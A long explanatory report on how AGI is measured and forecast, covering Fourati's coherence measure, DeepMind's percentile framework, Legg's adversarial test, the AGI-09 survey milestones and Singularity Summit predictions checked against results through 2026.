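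A related objection is to averaging at all. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that an average lets strength in one area make up for failure in another, whereas in people and in complex machines the weakest part often limits the whole. He replaces the ordinary average of the ten scores *s* with a family of averages:

*M*(*p*) = [(*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10]^(1/*p*)

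When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average, and as *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. A system with only two abilities, scored 100 and 25, has an ordinary average of 62.5. At *p* = 0, where the formula becomes the geometric mean, it gets 50, and at *p* = −1 it gets 40. Fourati averages the results for every *p* from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-5 falls from 58% (the total in the version he used) to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%.

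The direction of this correction seems right, but the exact scores deserve little weight. A geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the result depends on its size. GPT-5's geometric mean is about 15% if that number is a millionth of full marks and about 39% if it is a hundredth. Nobody can measure whether a model's memory is a millionth or a hundredth as good as a person's.

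Fourati also argued that his measure agreed better with outside tests, because GPT-5's 24% was close to the 18% that the model's strongest version scored on ARC-AGI-2. That agreement probably hasn't lasted, because models whose weights are still fixed after training now score about 95% on ARC-AGI-2, while a system with a zero for memory storage can't reach 40% on his measure even with full marks for everything else.

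Khoja and Hiscott partly agree with Fourati, writing that a full system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link. Taken literally, this means scoring a system by its lowest ability alone. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both get zero, and the score would not reflect any of the improvements between them. Fourati rejects this extreme for the same reason.

### DeepMind's comparison with a sample of people

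DeepMind's approach goes back to its 2023 framework, *Levels of AGI*, which separates how broad a system is from how well it performs. Performance runs from "emerging" (about the level of an unskilled person) through "competent" (at least the median skilled adult), "expert" (the 90th percentile) and "virtuoso" (the 99th) to "superhuman." A chess program can be superhuman but narrow, while the ChatGPT of 2023 was general but only emerging. Under this scheme, the question is which level of AGI has arrived rather than whether AGI has arrived, but the framework didn't include a set of tests for answering it.

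Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, set out how to build one. Eight of their ten faculties are basic: perception, producing output (such as speech or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is knowing what one knows, and executive functions include planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The proposed evaluation has three steps:

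1. Give the AI many tasks for each faculty, varied in format and difficulty. The tasks should be private, so that the AI can't have seen the answers, and outsiders should check the results.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
3. Work out, for each faculty, what percentage of these people the AI beats.

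The result might be that a system beats 98% of people at reasoning and 10% at learning. The scores aren't combined into a total, so a strong score doesn't offset a weak one. The percentages also have a clear meaning, unlike GPT-5's 57%.

Kahn took median performance on all ten faculties to be the threshold for AGI, but the paper never calls a system at that level AGI. It describes such a system as likely to do well in many real-world settings, and it recommends further scrutiny even for a system in the 99th percentile on all ten.

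Requiring at least the median score on all ten faculties is also a demanding standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would meet it (a half multiplied by itself ten times). But people who are good at one tend to be good at others, so the share is larger, though probably still well below half. If AGI means roughly what an ordinary person can do, many ordinary people would not qualify under this rule.

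So far the framework is mostly a plan. The paper's three profiles describe hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues found that good tests were missing for abilities including metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Kahn reports that DeepMind announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes to get outside researchers to write these tests.

### Do notes count as memory?

The two frameworks would probably lead to different judgments of the accounts department if its model kept notes. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortion" for a system using one strength to hide a weakness, such as rereading huge amounts of text because it can't store what it has learned. They think this takes a lot of computation and fails over weeks of work, and they suggest that real long-term memory might need a component that keeps adjusting the model's weights, the numbers set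 during training.

Burnell and colleagues judge a system only by what it can do. They take no position on how memory should work, and they recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools. If the system can later identify which client always pays late, it has remembered, whether the information was in its weights or in a file.

Burnell and colleagues admit that letting an AI use tools creates a problem, because crediting it with the results is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. An AI that can search the internet during a history quiz isn't showing how much history it remembers. Their solution is to give the human participants the same tools. That makes the comparison fair, but the quiz then no longer tests memory in either people or AI.

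The choice could change a system's score by up to ten points on Hendrycks's scale. An assistant that saves notes can easily do several of the memory tasks, such as recalling a grocery list or formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week, but a strict grader might still give it zero. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes this criticism more generally. It grants that the human theory gives the definition a stable core that its authors can't rewrite to suit themselves, but notes that they still chose the memory conditions, the weights and the way of combining scores. It also finds the definition unclear on whether a system that acts only when prompted can qualify.

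### Are human abilities the right categories?

The ten abilities come from a theory about differences between people, but the list leaves out part of that theory. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues omit six physical or sensory domains, such as touch and smell. They say they want to measure the mind and not its sensors or limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives sensorimotor ability half the weight in its generality score. A system with a perfect mind and no body would therefore score 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure but 50% on this one.

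The two lists of ten also differ. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed the same weight as mathematics, while DeepMind's team wants to measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware. DeepMind's team treats social cognition as its own faculty, but Hendrycks and colleagues spread it over several abilities, with reading faces under vision and understanding beliefs under reasoning.

A deeper objection is that these groups of abilities may not exist in machines. Psychologists treat reading and vocabulary as related because people who are good at one are usually good at the other. Language models learn differently from people, so their strengths may cluster differently. A good result on a few sample tasks might then be weak evidence of ability in the rest of the category. Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies which found that many AI abilities improve together as companies use more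 computing power in training. This is some evidence of a common factor in machines, but the same pattern would appear if every ability simply improved with scale, and it doesn't show that the human groupings are right for machines.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so there is nothing else to copy. They also test narrow abilities separately instead of assuming that one implies another. Burnell and colleagues concede more, since they expect that some human faculties won't matter for machines and that machines will have abilities with no human counterpart, such as the laser sensing some already use. They call their list a starting point.

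Categories of human ability are easier to defend if the question is whether a machine can do what people do. A machine that fails at social cognition can't do everything people do, however its abilities are organized internally. These categories are much less suitable for predicting what a machine will do next or for finding abilities nobody thought to look for.

### Legg's search for failures

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, Shane Legg said that generality is hard to measure because it is much easier to build a test for one specific thing. He has since placed his standard for AGI, doing what people can typically do, at the bottom of a scale and called it "minimal AGI." "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, including inventing scientific theories and composing symphonies, and superintelligence lies beyond that. Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean something close to full AGI, so he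 and Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, disagree more about when to start using the word than about the goal.

The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* summarizes Legg's two-stage test for AGI. The system must first pass a large set of typical human tasks. Teams of people then look for a weakness, for months if necessary, with access to every detail of the system. If they can't find one, it passes.

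The second stage addresses the main problem with any list, which is that developers prepare for what is on it. It resembles Chollet's rule about inventing tasks that defeat AI, except that Legg's search ends. The teams would quickly find the accounts department model's weakness by teaching it something on Monday and asking about it on Friday.

Yet the test may be too hard. A team that studied one healthy adult for months would find ordinary tasks that she fails, such as reading a map or remembering faces, but nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. The judges would have to decide how many failures to allow and how serious they may be, which brings back some of the discretion that Legg's test was supposed to remove. A fair version might have a second team study a few people for just as long, then compare the two teams' findings.

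### Checking Astra against the older tests

On September 10, 2026, a week after Astra's release, the AGI Society collected tests that researchers had proposed over several decades and looked for Astra's results on them. Many of the tests came from a survey presented at the AGI-20 conference.

Most of the direct evidence comes from recent benchmarks. Besides ARC-AGI-3, these include OpenAI's own figures, such as 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. Because 58% on a very hard test can be more impressive than 98% on an easier one, these scores are not enough to conclude that mathematics is far ahead of practical work.

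The Society cites evidence from earlier GPT models for two of the oldest proposals, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test. To pass the Lovelace test, a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain from the way they built it. That test made more sense for handwritten programs. The engineers who train a language model can't fully explain how it writes an ordinary email, so the model could pass without unusual creativity.

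The Society also warns against combining the abilities of different systems. The Navier–Stokes proof, for example, came from a stronger model than Astra. The same caution applies to evidence from earlier GPT models. Astra is very probably a better conversationalist than GPT-4.5, but it may be less willing to pose as a person.

Several other tests on the Society's list ask for much more than answers on a screen, and there seems to have been no public trial of Astra on any of them:

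- **The coffee test**, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. A machine enters an unfamiliar home and makes coffee, which means finding the coffee maker, the mugs and the water.
- **The robot student test.** A machine enrolls at a university, takes the same classes as everyone else and earns a degree.
- **The employment test**, from the AI researcher Nils Nilsson. Machines have to do the jobs that people are paid to do.
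- **The Piaget-MacGyver room.** A machine has to pass any test that someone can build from the ordinary objects in a room, including tests it has never met.

The coffee test needs a robot, so Astra alone can't take it. Astra could probably pass many of the written exams in the robot student test, but a degree also requires remembering material from earlier courses for years. The employment test is the closest to OpenAI's definition of AGI. A company could try a version of it by giving Astra one desk job for six months and comparing its work with a new employee's.

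## Which milestones named by AGI researchers in 2009 have been reached?

Few of the older tests that the AGI Society collected came with a date. But in March 2009, three researchers asked people at an AGI conference when they expected AI to reach four milestones: solving problems as well as a third-grader, passing a Turing test, doing Nobel-quality science and going beyond human intelligence. AI has since reached some version of the first three, well ahead of the typical forecast, but it is much less clear whether it has reached the stricter versions.

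### Who answered, and what they were asked

Ben Goertzel, his sociologist father Ted, and Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, questioned 21 people at AGI-09, the second conference in the series, in Washington, D.C. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes the respondents. Eleven were academics, including six PhD students. Six led research at independent AI groups or information technology organizations, two worked for large corporations, one was an administrator at a nonprofit and one was a software patent attorney. All but four were doing AI research at the time.

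For each milestone, respondents gave a best guess and the dates by which they saw a 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% chance of reaching it. They were also asked which technical approach would work, whether the first AGI would have a body, what a huge increase in funding would do, and how likely the outcome was to be bad for humanity. They answered on paper and not anonymously, as Müller and Bostrom note in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Eighteen of the 21 also answered follow-up questions by email, according to Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019).

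The survey had only 21 respondents, and AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* notes that people who attend an AGI conference are probably more optimistic than most. The survey is still useful because it asked about achievements as well as "AGI," so readers can check most of the answers without first defining AGI.

The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would pass the Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The table lists the 50% dates for all four milestones. The dates for schoolwork and science come from Müller and Bostrom, and the date for superhuman intelligence comes from *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018).

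| Milestone | Median date for a 50% chance | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Third-grade schoolwork | 2030 | Models passed the exams by 2023 at the latest |
| Turing test | 2040 | Models have passed five-minute versions; an hour is untested |
| Nobel-quality science | 2045 | Reached in mathematics, with some human help |
| Superhuman intelligence | 2045 | Reached on many tasks, but not across the board |

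### Schoolwork

Goertzel and colleagues worded the first milestone as solving problems as well as a third-grade student, while AI Impacts describes it as passing an online third-grade test. Passing a test is much easier than matching a child, and AI passed school tests years ago. In 2019 the Allen Institute for AI reported that its program Aristo correctly answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions on an eighth-grade science exam, not counting questions with diagrams. Aristo could do little else. GPT-4 was far broader, and in 2023, seven years before the median date, it did well enough on SAT mathematics to leave no serious doubt that it could do third-grade arithmetic.

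One respondent had warned that a machine might pass a third-grade exam through better language processing "without actually creating an AI as intelligent as a third-grade child."

That description fit the next 15 years very well. In 2024, researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks to grade-school word problems, and the accuracy of language models fell by as much as 65%. Suppose a girl picks 40 pears on Monday and 30 on Tuesday, and five of Tuesday's pears are rather small. She has 70 pears, but in problems like this many models subtracted the small ones. They had learned the usual pattern of word problems, in which every number matters. Newer models are much harder to trick in this way, but the episode shows that a model could score high on exams and still make a mistake that few third-graders would make.

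American third-graders are eight or nine years old, about the age that Toby Walsh and Yann LeCun chose for their comparisons with current AI. A third-grade exam does not test the physical skills LeCun had in mind, or whether a model keeps learning through the school year as a child does. AI reached the exam milestone early, but asking whether it has matched a third-grader's abilities is roughly the same as asking whether AGI has arrived.

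### Five minutes of conversation, or an hour?

"Turing test" could mean several things in 2009 too. AI Impacts notes that some respondents asked which version the survey meant. The surveyors told them to think of a one-hour test, since a chatbot might use tricks to pass a five-minute one. Respondents who didn't ask had to choose a version themselves, so the median of 2040 probably mixes forecasts about different tests.

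The best-known experiment since then used the short version. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran two randomized trials whose plans they had registered in advance. A judge exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, and after five minutes had to decide which was the person. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة تختبر قدرة الذكاء الاصطناعي على تقليد البشر في المحادثة*, nearly 500 people took part, some of them students at the University of California San Diego and others recruited from Prolific, a website for paid research.

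If judges can't tell the partners apart, they should pick the AI about half the time. BGR's *Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans* gives the results:

| System | How often judges took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, playing a persona | 56% |
| ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

The persona was a young, introverted person who spends a lot of time online. Without those detailed instructions, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and Llama to 38%, as Rao (2026) also reports in *AI has passed the Turing test*. GPT-4.5 therefore had the ability to pass but showed it only when told how to behave.

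Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time. Judges who couldn't distinguish the two partners at all would have picked it only half the time. These judges did notice a difference, but they had the wrong idea of what people sound like. Reversing their answers would have made them right 73% of the time. *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026) describes one judge who was 87% confident that GPT-4.5 was the person because of its "human vibes."

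*Beyond pass or fail* (2026) argues that standard Turing tests can't show why a machine passed. Its answers may really resemble a person's, or the particular judge may have failed to use a difference between them. The paper proposes to separate these explanations partly by having AI systems judge alongside people. If an AI judge can reliably tell apart human and machine answers that human judges couldn't, the answers were distinguishable.

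Less is known about longer conversations. Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, followed Turing's original instructions as closely as they could, and only one participant mistook GPT-4 for a person. Participants needed more than five minutes to decide, and Temtsin and colleagues suspect that models passed in other experiments because the time limits were shorter. But GPT-4 was already an old model by then, so it's unclear how much of the result was due to the extra time and how much to the weaker AI.

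The journal version of Jones and Bergen's study, published in May 2026, included a separate replication in which some conversations lasted 15 minutes, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Popular AI reports that GPT-5 also passed a version of the test. Fifteen minutes is a quarter of the time the surveyors had in mind.

Other recent trials changed the setting instead:

- **Finnish.** *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. In 36 games, judges ended up right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times, so the model passed. With so few games, though, the judges could have been somewhat better than chance without the experiment showing it.
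- **Group chat.** In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people were right 72% of the time. An answer counted only if they correctly sorted all three of the others in a four-member chat room, so guessing would have worked one time in eight. The AI systems wrote messages more than three times as long as people's, which can't have helped them. They had general instructions but no special training, and at least one was a small model.
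- **Speech.** In *Human or Machine?* (2026), no system convinced judges that it was human more than 38% of the time, in English or Chinese. Real speakers managed 87% in English and 70% in Chinese. The length of the dialogue made no significant difference, which is mild evidence against the idea that time alone exposes a machine. But these systems were much easier to detect than GPT-4.5 in text, so they may simply have given themselves away at once.

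AI passed the five-minute Turing test about 15 years before the median forecast, but well within the range that respondents gave. No one seems to have held a public hour-long test. A current model with a good persona would probably pass one with ordinary judges, since newer models are better at staying consistent over long stretches of text. It is less clear that it would pass with expert judges or in the two-hour contest in Kurzweil's bet with Kapor.

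### Nobel-quality science, and who did it

There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, but mathematics is where AI has come closest to this milestone. The best example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Thousands of results in number theory assume it is true.

Alpöge, the mathematician who worked with Claude, guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The people who maintain Lean certified it as correct the day after Alpöge released it.

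Suppose a doctoral student had done what Claude did, and her adviser had done what Alpöge did. The adviser would get credit for knowing which approach was promising, but few mathematicians would deny that the student's work was of the highest quality. The 2009 milestone requires work of that standard but doesn't require the AI to work alone, so the same judgment seems to apply to Claude. The bet between Marcus and Brundage is stricter because it allows little or no human involvement.

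Other results from 2026 had less human involvement. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. People chose the problems but didn't guide the model through the proofs. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reports. Most of the problems were far less important than the Riemann hypothesis.

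Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* explains that the result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025, after decades of work. If their proof was of prize-winning quality, the more general one surely is too. Together with the Navier–Stokes proof, these results make it difficult to argue that the Riemann hypothesis was a lucky exception or that Alpöge must have been essential.

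It is less clear whether the milestone has been reached in the sciences that have Nobel Prizes. Unlike a mathematical proof, a discovery in medicine usually takes years of laboratory experiments, some of which fail because equipment breaks or the animals are stressed. AI can suggest experiments and analyze the data, but so far people do most of the work of running them.

Work with AI has nevertheless won a Nobel Prize. In 2024 Demis Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the chemistry prize for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Researchers at an AGI conference probably didn't mean this kind of achievement, because the prize went to the people who built the program and AlphaFold is narrow. But it shows that their milestone is ambiguous, since AI can produce a Nobel-quality result without anything like a laureate's general ability.

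If mathematics counts, AI reached the milestone of Nobel-quality work 19 years before the median predicted date. Seven of the 21 respondents came much closer. They expected such work within 20 years, as destinyland noted in *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, a post on the technology site Slashdot.

### Superhuman at what?

Respondents were most divided on the last milestone, "going beyond the human level to superhuman intelligence." In a blog post about the survey, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Elhefnawy (2010) counted eleven who expected superhuman AI by the 2040s and nine who answered "never." The median answer of 2045 gives a misleading impression of agreement, because it would have been "never" if two of those eleven had answered "never" instead.

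AI already exceeds nearly everyone at many intellectual tasks. No person knows as many subjects or reads as quickly. No individual mathematician could match Astra's near-perfect score on FrontierMath, because the problems come from so many specialties. AI does worse than people at fewer things than it used to, but these still include getting better at a job over several months and most ordinary physical work.

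The milestone becomes more precise if it covers all jobs at once. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a definition that requires AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the people. Experts gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does, their median date was 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, was 2047.

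These dates are slightly later than the 2045 that the AGI-09 group gave for superhuman intelligence, even though the experts answered in the spring of 2026, with 17 more years of evidence. One reason may be the word "every," since an AI that outdid the best lawyers, accountants and programmers but was a mediocre school counselor would not qualify. Another may be that the survey came before Astra, Fable 5.2 and the autumn's proofs. But the survey also shows that people who know the field well can look at systems that are superhuman in many ways and still expect fully superhuman AI to take decades.

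One 2009 respondent predicted that in 30 years, computers would probably do virtually all the intellectual work of doctors, lawyers, scientists and programmers "for pennies an hour." This forecast, which runs to 2039, is easier to check than one about superhuman intelligence. Computers already do much of the programming, but "pennies" looks optimistic for the best models on hard problems, given the cost of Astra's record run on ARC-AGI-3.

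### The argument over the order

Goertzel and colleagues were surprised by how little the respondents agreed on which milestone would come first. Nearly all of them expected superhuman intelligence to come last, or at the same time as another milestone, but they ordered the other three in many different ways.

Children learn to hold a conversation and do schoolwork long before any of them wins a Nobel Prize. The median predictions follow the same order, and so did events, at least if a five-minute Turing test counts. AI passed the school exams by 2023, the short Turing test in 2025 and the threshold for great mathematics in 2026. But AI progressed much faster than people, who typically need decades to get from holding a conversation to prize-winning research. It went from Jones and Bergen's experiment to the Riemann hypothesis in about 20 months.

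Some respondents rejected the human pattern altogether and argued that the Turing test would be harder than Nobel-quality science. One wrote that to pass as a person, a machine must "skillfully hide" its "mental superiorities." Another said that the machine would need the same intelligence as a machine scientist and would also have to fake human irrationality, imperfection and emotion.

Jones and Bergen's results fit this argument well. The same model, GPT-4.5, scored 36% without instructions to act like a particular person and 73% with them. The improvement came from acting rather than from greater intelligence, as these respondents had said.

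The researchers were less right about how much time and money it would take to make a computer imitate a human. One respondent saw no compelling reason to spend either on teaching a computer to pretend to be less intelligent than it is. He later identified himself on his blog, in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (int4um, 2010). Nobody had to develop this ability separately. Language models learn from enormous amounts of ordinary human writing, including bad jokes and half-finished thoughts, so a page of instructions is enough to make one convincingly imitate a bored 20-year-old.

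But int4um had a much harder test in mind. He assumed that the judges would understand psychiatry, brain function and AI well enough to expose an inferior mind fairly quickly. By that standard, AI has produced great mathematics before passing the Turing test, as he expected. The survey doesn't show which order was correct because its respondents were forecasting different tests.

### Did an integrated design win?

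The survey also asked what kind of software the first AGI would use. The options included formal neural networks, probability theory, uncertain logic, evolutionary learning, a large hand-coded knowledge base and an integrative design combining several of these. A majority preferred an integrative design, according to *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011). Probability theory did best among the specific techniques, but none of them had more than a few strong supporters.

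In 2009 one program could plan, another could recognize objects and a third could draw logical conclusions, but none could do all three. It was natural to hope that general intelligence would come from building a part for each ability and working out how the parts should communicate. Even in late 2012 and 2013, when Müller and Bostrom polled a larger group, 42% chose integrated cognitive architectures as one of the approaches likely to contribute most, compared with 40% for neural networks, 37% for faster hardware and 36% for large datasets.

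Those last three together form the basic recipe for a large language model. A single neural network learned to translate, write programs, answer legal questions and describe pictures, mostly by practicing prediction on a very large dataset. Nobody had to write separate parts for translation and programming and then connect them. The majority at AGI-09 was wrong on the central question of where general ability would come from.

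Defenders of integration can point out that a modern system is more than one network. Astra uses a harness, tools and a store of notes, and developers add reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) after the initial training. Some recent progress came from better combinations of this kind, as the harness's effect on Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score showed.

But the same test suggests that most of the ability is in the network, since GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse than Astra with similar help, and a harness with no model in it could hardly play. Developers today mostly combine one very capable network with some fairly ordinary software, whereas in the designs of 2009 the intelligence was supposed to come from the way the parts worked together.

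Goertzel has continued to favor integrating different algorithms. He told the World Economric Forum (2018) that the field probably already had the core algorithms but needed to connect them differently, and he expected human-level AI in less than ten years. Two years later, he said that the laboratories around Microsoft and Google were pursuing "intellectual dead ends," according to Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020). He thought it fairly likely that his own integrated design, OpenCog Hyperon, could reach human-level AGI in five to seven years with reasonable funding.

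His date of 2028 may prove more accurate than his choice of approach. The approaches dismissed as dead ends have since produced the systems behind every milestone in the table. They may still stall before they learn as people do, and an integrated memory of the sort Goertzel wants may turn out to be what they lack, but the evidence so far is heavily against this.

### What money could buy

Most respondents thought that even $100 billion a year for AGI research would make little difference. AI Impacts reports that it moved their forecasts by only a few years. (Because of a typing error, the questionnaire sometimes gave the sum as $1 billion, so not everyone was answering the same question.)

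Many of those who doubted that massive funding would help believed that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people, which money can't guarantee. Some thought massive funding would slow research by turning scholars' attention to money and administration. Others cited Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s, a well-funded national effort that bet on a single approach and failed. If funding were available, they wanted modest sums for many groups rather than one giant crash program. Goertzel and colleagues note that these people would have been among the first to benefit from more funding, so their doubts were very likely sincere.

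In his blog post, int4um disagreed, writing that a well-designed project could almost certainly succeed in ten years with $2 billion to $4 billion. The project would initially give many teams $10 million to $30 million each, then gradually move money to whichever teams got the best results.

The money eventually came from companies, not governments. The largest technology firms now spend well over $100 billion a year on data centers, mainly for AI. Much of that buys computing power, which the respondents hardly mentioned in their comments. They thought of money as a way to hire researchers, and a hundred researchers don't have a great idea a hundred times as fast as one. But one good idea could keep producing better results for years as companies applied more computing power and data to it, both of which are very easy to buy.

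The respondents deserve some credit. The idea in question, the transformer, is the type of neural network behind today's language models, and it came from a 2017 paper by eight people. If a government had started spending $100 billion a year in 2010, it might well have put most of the money into hand-coded knowledge and integrated architectures and achieved little. Money was most useful after small, cheap experiments had shown where to spend it, which is close to int4um's plan of funding many teams and then basing further funding on the results.

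The majority was most clearly wrong about concentrating funding. According to Baum and colleagues, respondents were especially skeptical of massive funding for only a few approaches. The industry has since put most of its money into variations on a single approach, which produced GPT-4.5, Astra and Claude. This may have been a lucky bet, and the history of the Fifth Generation project was a good reason to advise against it. But with much less money, the Turing test pass of 2025 and the proofs of 2026 would almost certainly have come later, perhaps much closer to the dates the respondents gave.

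## What did Singularity Summit speakers expect, and how has it held up?

Around the time of the AGI-09 survey, better-known people made forecasts at the Singularity Summits. Several of them now run AI laboratories or argue in public about whether AGI has arrived.

The Summits were yearly conferences on AI and future technology that ran from 2006 to 2012. The institute now called MIRI founded them with Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, each had about 25 speakers over two days and usually drew more than 800 people. The singularity is a hypothetical time when machines become more intelligent than people and the future becomes nearly impossible to foresee. The novelist Vernor Vinge compared it to a black hole because an outside observer can't see past a black hole's edge, according to Bailey's *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans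 Around As Pets?* (2007).

Many computer scientists thought this was silly. Ariel Rabkin, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, told Forbes (2009) that "human-comparable AI is really hard" and that nobody was close to it. The audiences included skeptics too. In 2009 the engineer Itamar Arel suggested that AGI was perhaps ten years away and asked for a show of hands. Khan recalls in *Singularity Summit 2009* that most of the room disagreed, and AGI did not arrive within those ten years.

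### Which dates have passed?

The table lists the main dated forecasts by people who spoke at the Summits. Some of them made their forecasts elsewhere.

| Forecast | Due | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Voss, 2007: AI "quite likely" in under five years, "almost certainly" in under ten | 2012 and 2017 | Missed |
| Goertzel, 2007: a positive singularity in nine years, if people really try | 2016 | Missed, but nobody tried in the way he meant |
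| Arel, 2009: AGI in perhaps ten years | About 2019 | Missed |
| Legg, 2011: a "proto-AGI" within eight years | End of 2019 | Something close appeared in 2022 |
| Kurzweil, 2007: a $1,000 laptop with enough power to simulate a brain | 2022 | Missed, by his own estimate of the brain |
| Legg, 2011: human-level AGI, most likely in 2025, with a mean of 2028 | Spread over decades | Open |
| Kurzweil: a computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open; models have passed short versions |
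| Kurzweil: the singularity | 2045 | Open |

Voss, who founded a company called Adaptive A.I., made the boldest of these forecasts and attached no conditions to it, so he has the least excuse for being wrong. Kurzweil's laptop forecast is harder to judge because nobody knows how much computing a brain does. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimated around 10^16 calculations per second. A $1,000 laptop in 2022 could do less than a hundredth of that.

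Goertzel kept his date at 2016 from 2006 to 2009 instead of pushing it back. He gave a talk in 2006 called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity," and MIRI lists his 2007 talk as "Nine Years." In 2009 he told the audience that he had seven years left, according to a live report in The New Atlantis (2009).

The most famous AI achievement of 2016 was the victory of DeepMind's program AlphaGo over Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. But AlphaGo couldn't play chess. Goertzel had complained of a similar limitation in 2007, when he said that the chess computer Deep Blue couldn't play checkers or Go, according to Ugotrade's *Artificial General Intelligence in Second Life* (2007).

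Goertzel made his forecast conditional in the rest of the title, "If We Really, Really Try." In 2009 he said the effort needed money and C++ programmers, and his own project never got much of either, so the forecast isn't strictly false. But it probably would have failed even if the condition had been met. The systems that later showed broad ability relied on the transformer, which didn't exist until 2017, and on far more computing power than anyone was using for AI in 2007. A well-funded team building Goertzel's design would have had neither. In another 2007 talk, he admitted that it is much easier to predict what will happen than when (Goertzel 2007), and Stuart Armstrong told the 2012 Summit much the same about AI forecasters in general.

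### Legg's forecast, with the numbers worked out

Shane Legg spoke at the 2010 Summit, but his best-known forecast comes from a blog post of December 31, 2011. He predicted when human-level AGI would arrive using a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, assuming that nothing "crazy" happened, such as a nuclear war. This is much more informative than a single date because readers can work out the probability he assigned to each year.

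A log-normal distribution suits waiting times. It can't go below zero, it rises to a peak, and it has a long tail on the right for the possibility that the wait is very long. The mode is the peak, the single most likely time. The tail pulls the mean later than the mode, and the median falls between them. If μ and σ are the mean and the standard deviation of the logarithm of the wait, then:

mode = e^(μ − σ²)  median = e^μ  mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

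Counting from the end of 2011, the mode is 14 years and the mean is 17.

1. Dividing the mean by the mode gives e^(3σ²/2) = 17/14, or about 1.21. That makes σ about 0.36.
2. Putting σ back into the formula for the mean gives a μ of about 2.77. The median wait is therefore e^2.77, or about 15.9 years, which is late 2027.
3. The end of 2026 is 15 years out. The logarithm of 15 is 0.17 standard deviations below μ, and a normal distribution has about 43% of its probability below that point.

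| By the end of | Chance of human-level AGI |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 1% |
| 2025 | 36% |
| 2026 | 43% |
| 2027 | 50% |
| 2028 | 57% |
| 2030 | 69% |
| 2036 | 89% |

These figures are a little more exact than Legg's wording. If he meant mid-2025 and mid-2028, the chance by the end of 2026 rises to 47%.

He may also have been less sure than the curve implies. In an email interview from the same period, he gave a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. The 50% figure roughly matches the curve, but the curve gives only 1% by 2018 and over 99% by 2050. People often estimate the tails of their own distributions badly, and it isn't clear which figures better reflect his view.

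Legg gave a 57% chance that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2026, so its absence then would be only weak evidence against his forecast. An imaginary skeptic in 2011 might have given AGI only a 5% chance of arriving by that date. If it has not arrived, the evidence favors the skeptic over Legg by 95 to 57, or less than two to one. If it has, the evidence favors Legg by 43 to 5, or more than eight to one. His forecast would start to look bad in the late 2030s if AGI still had not arrived.

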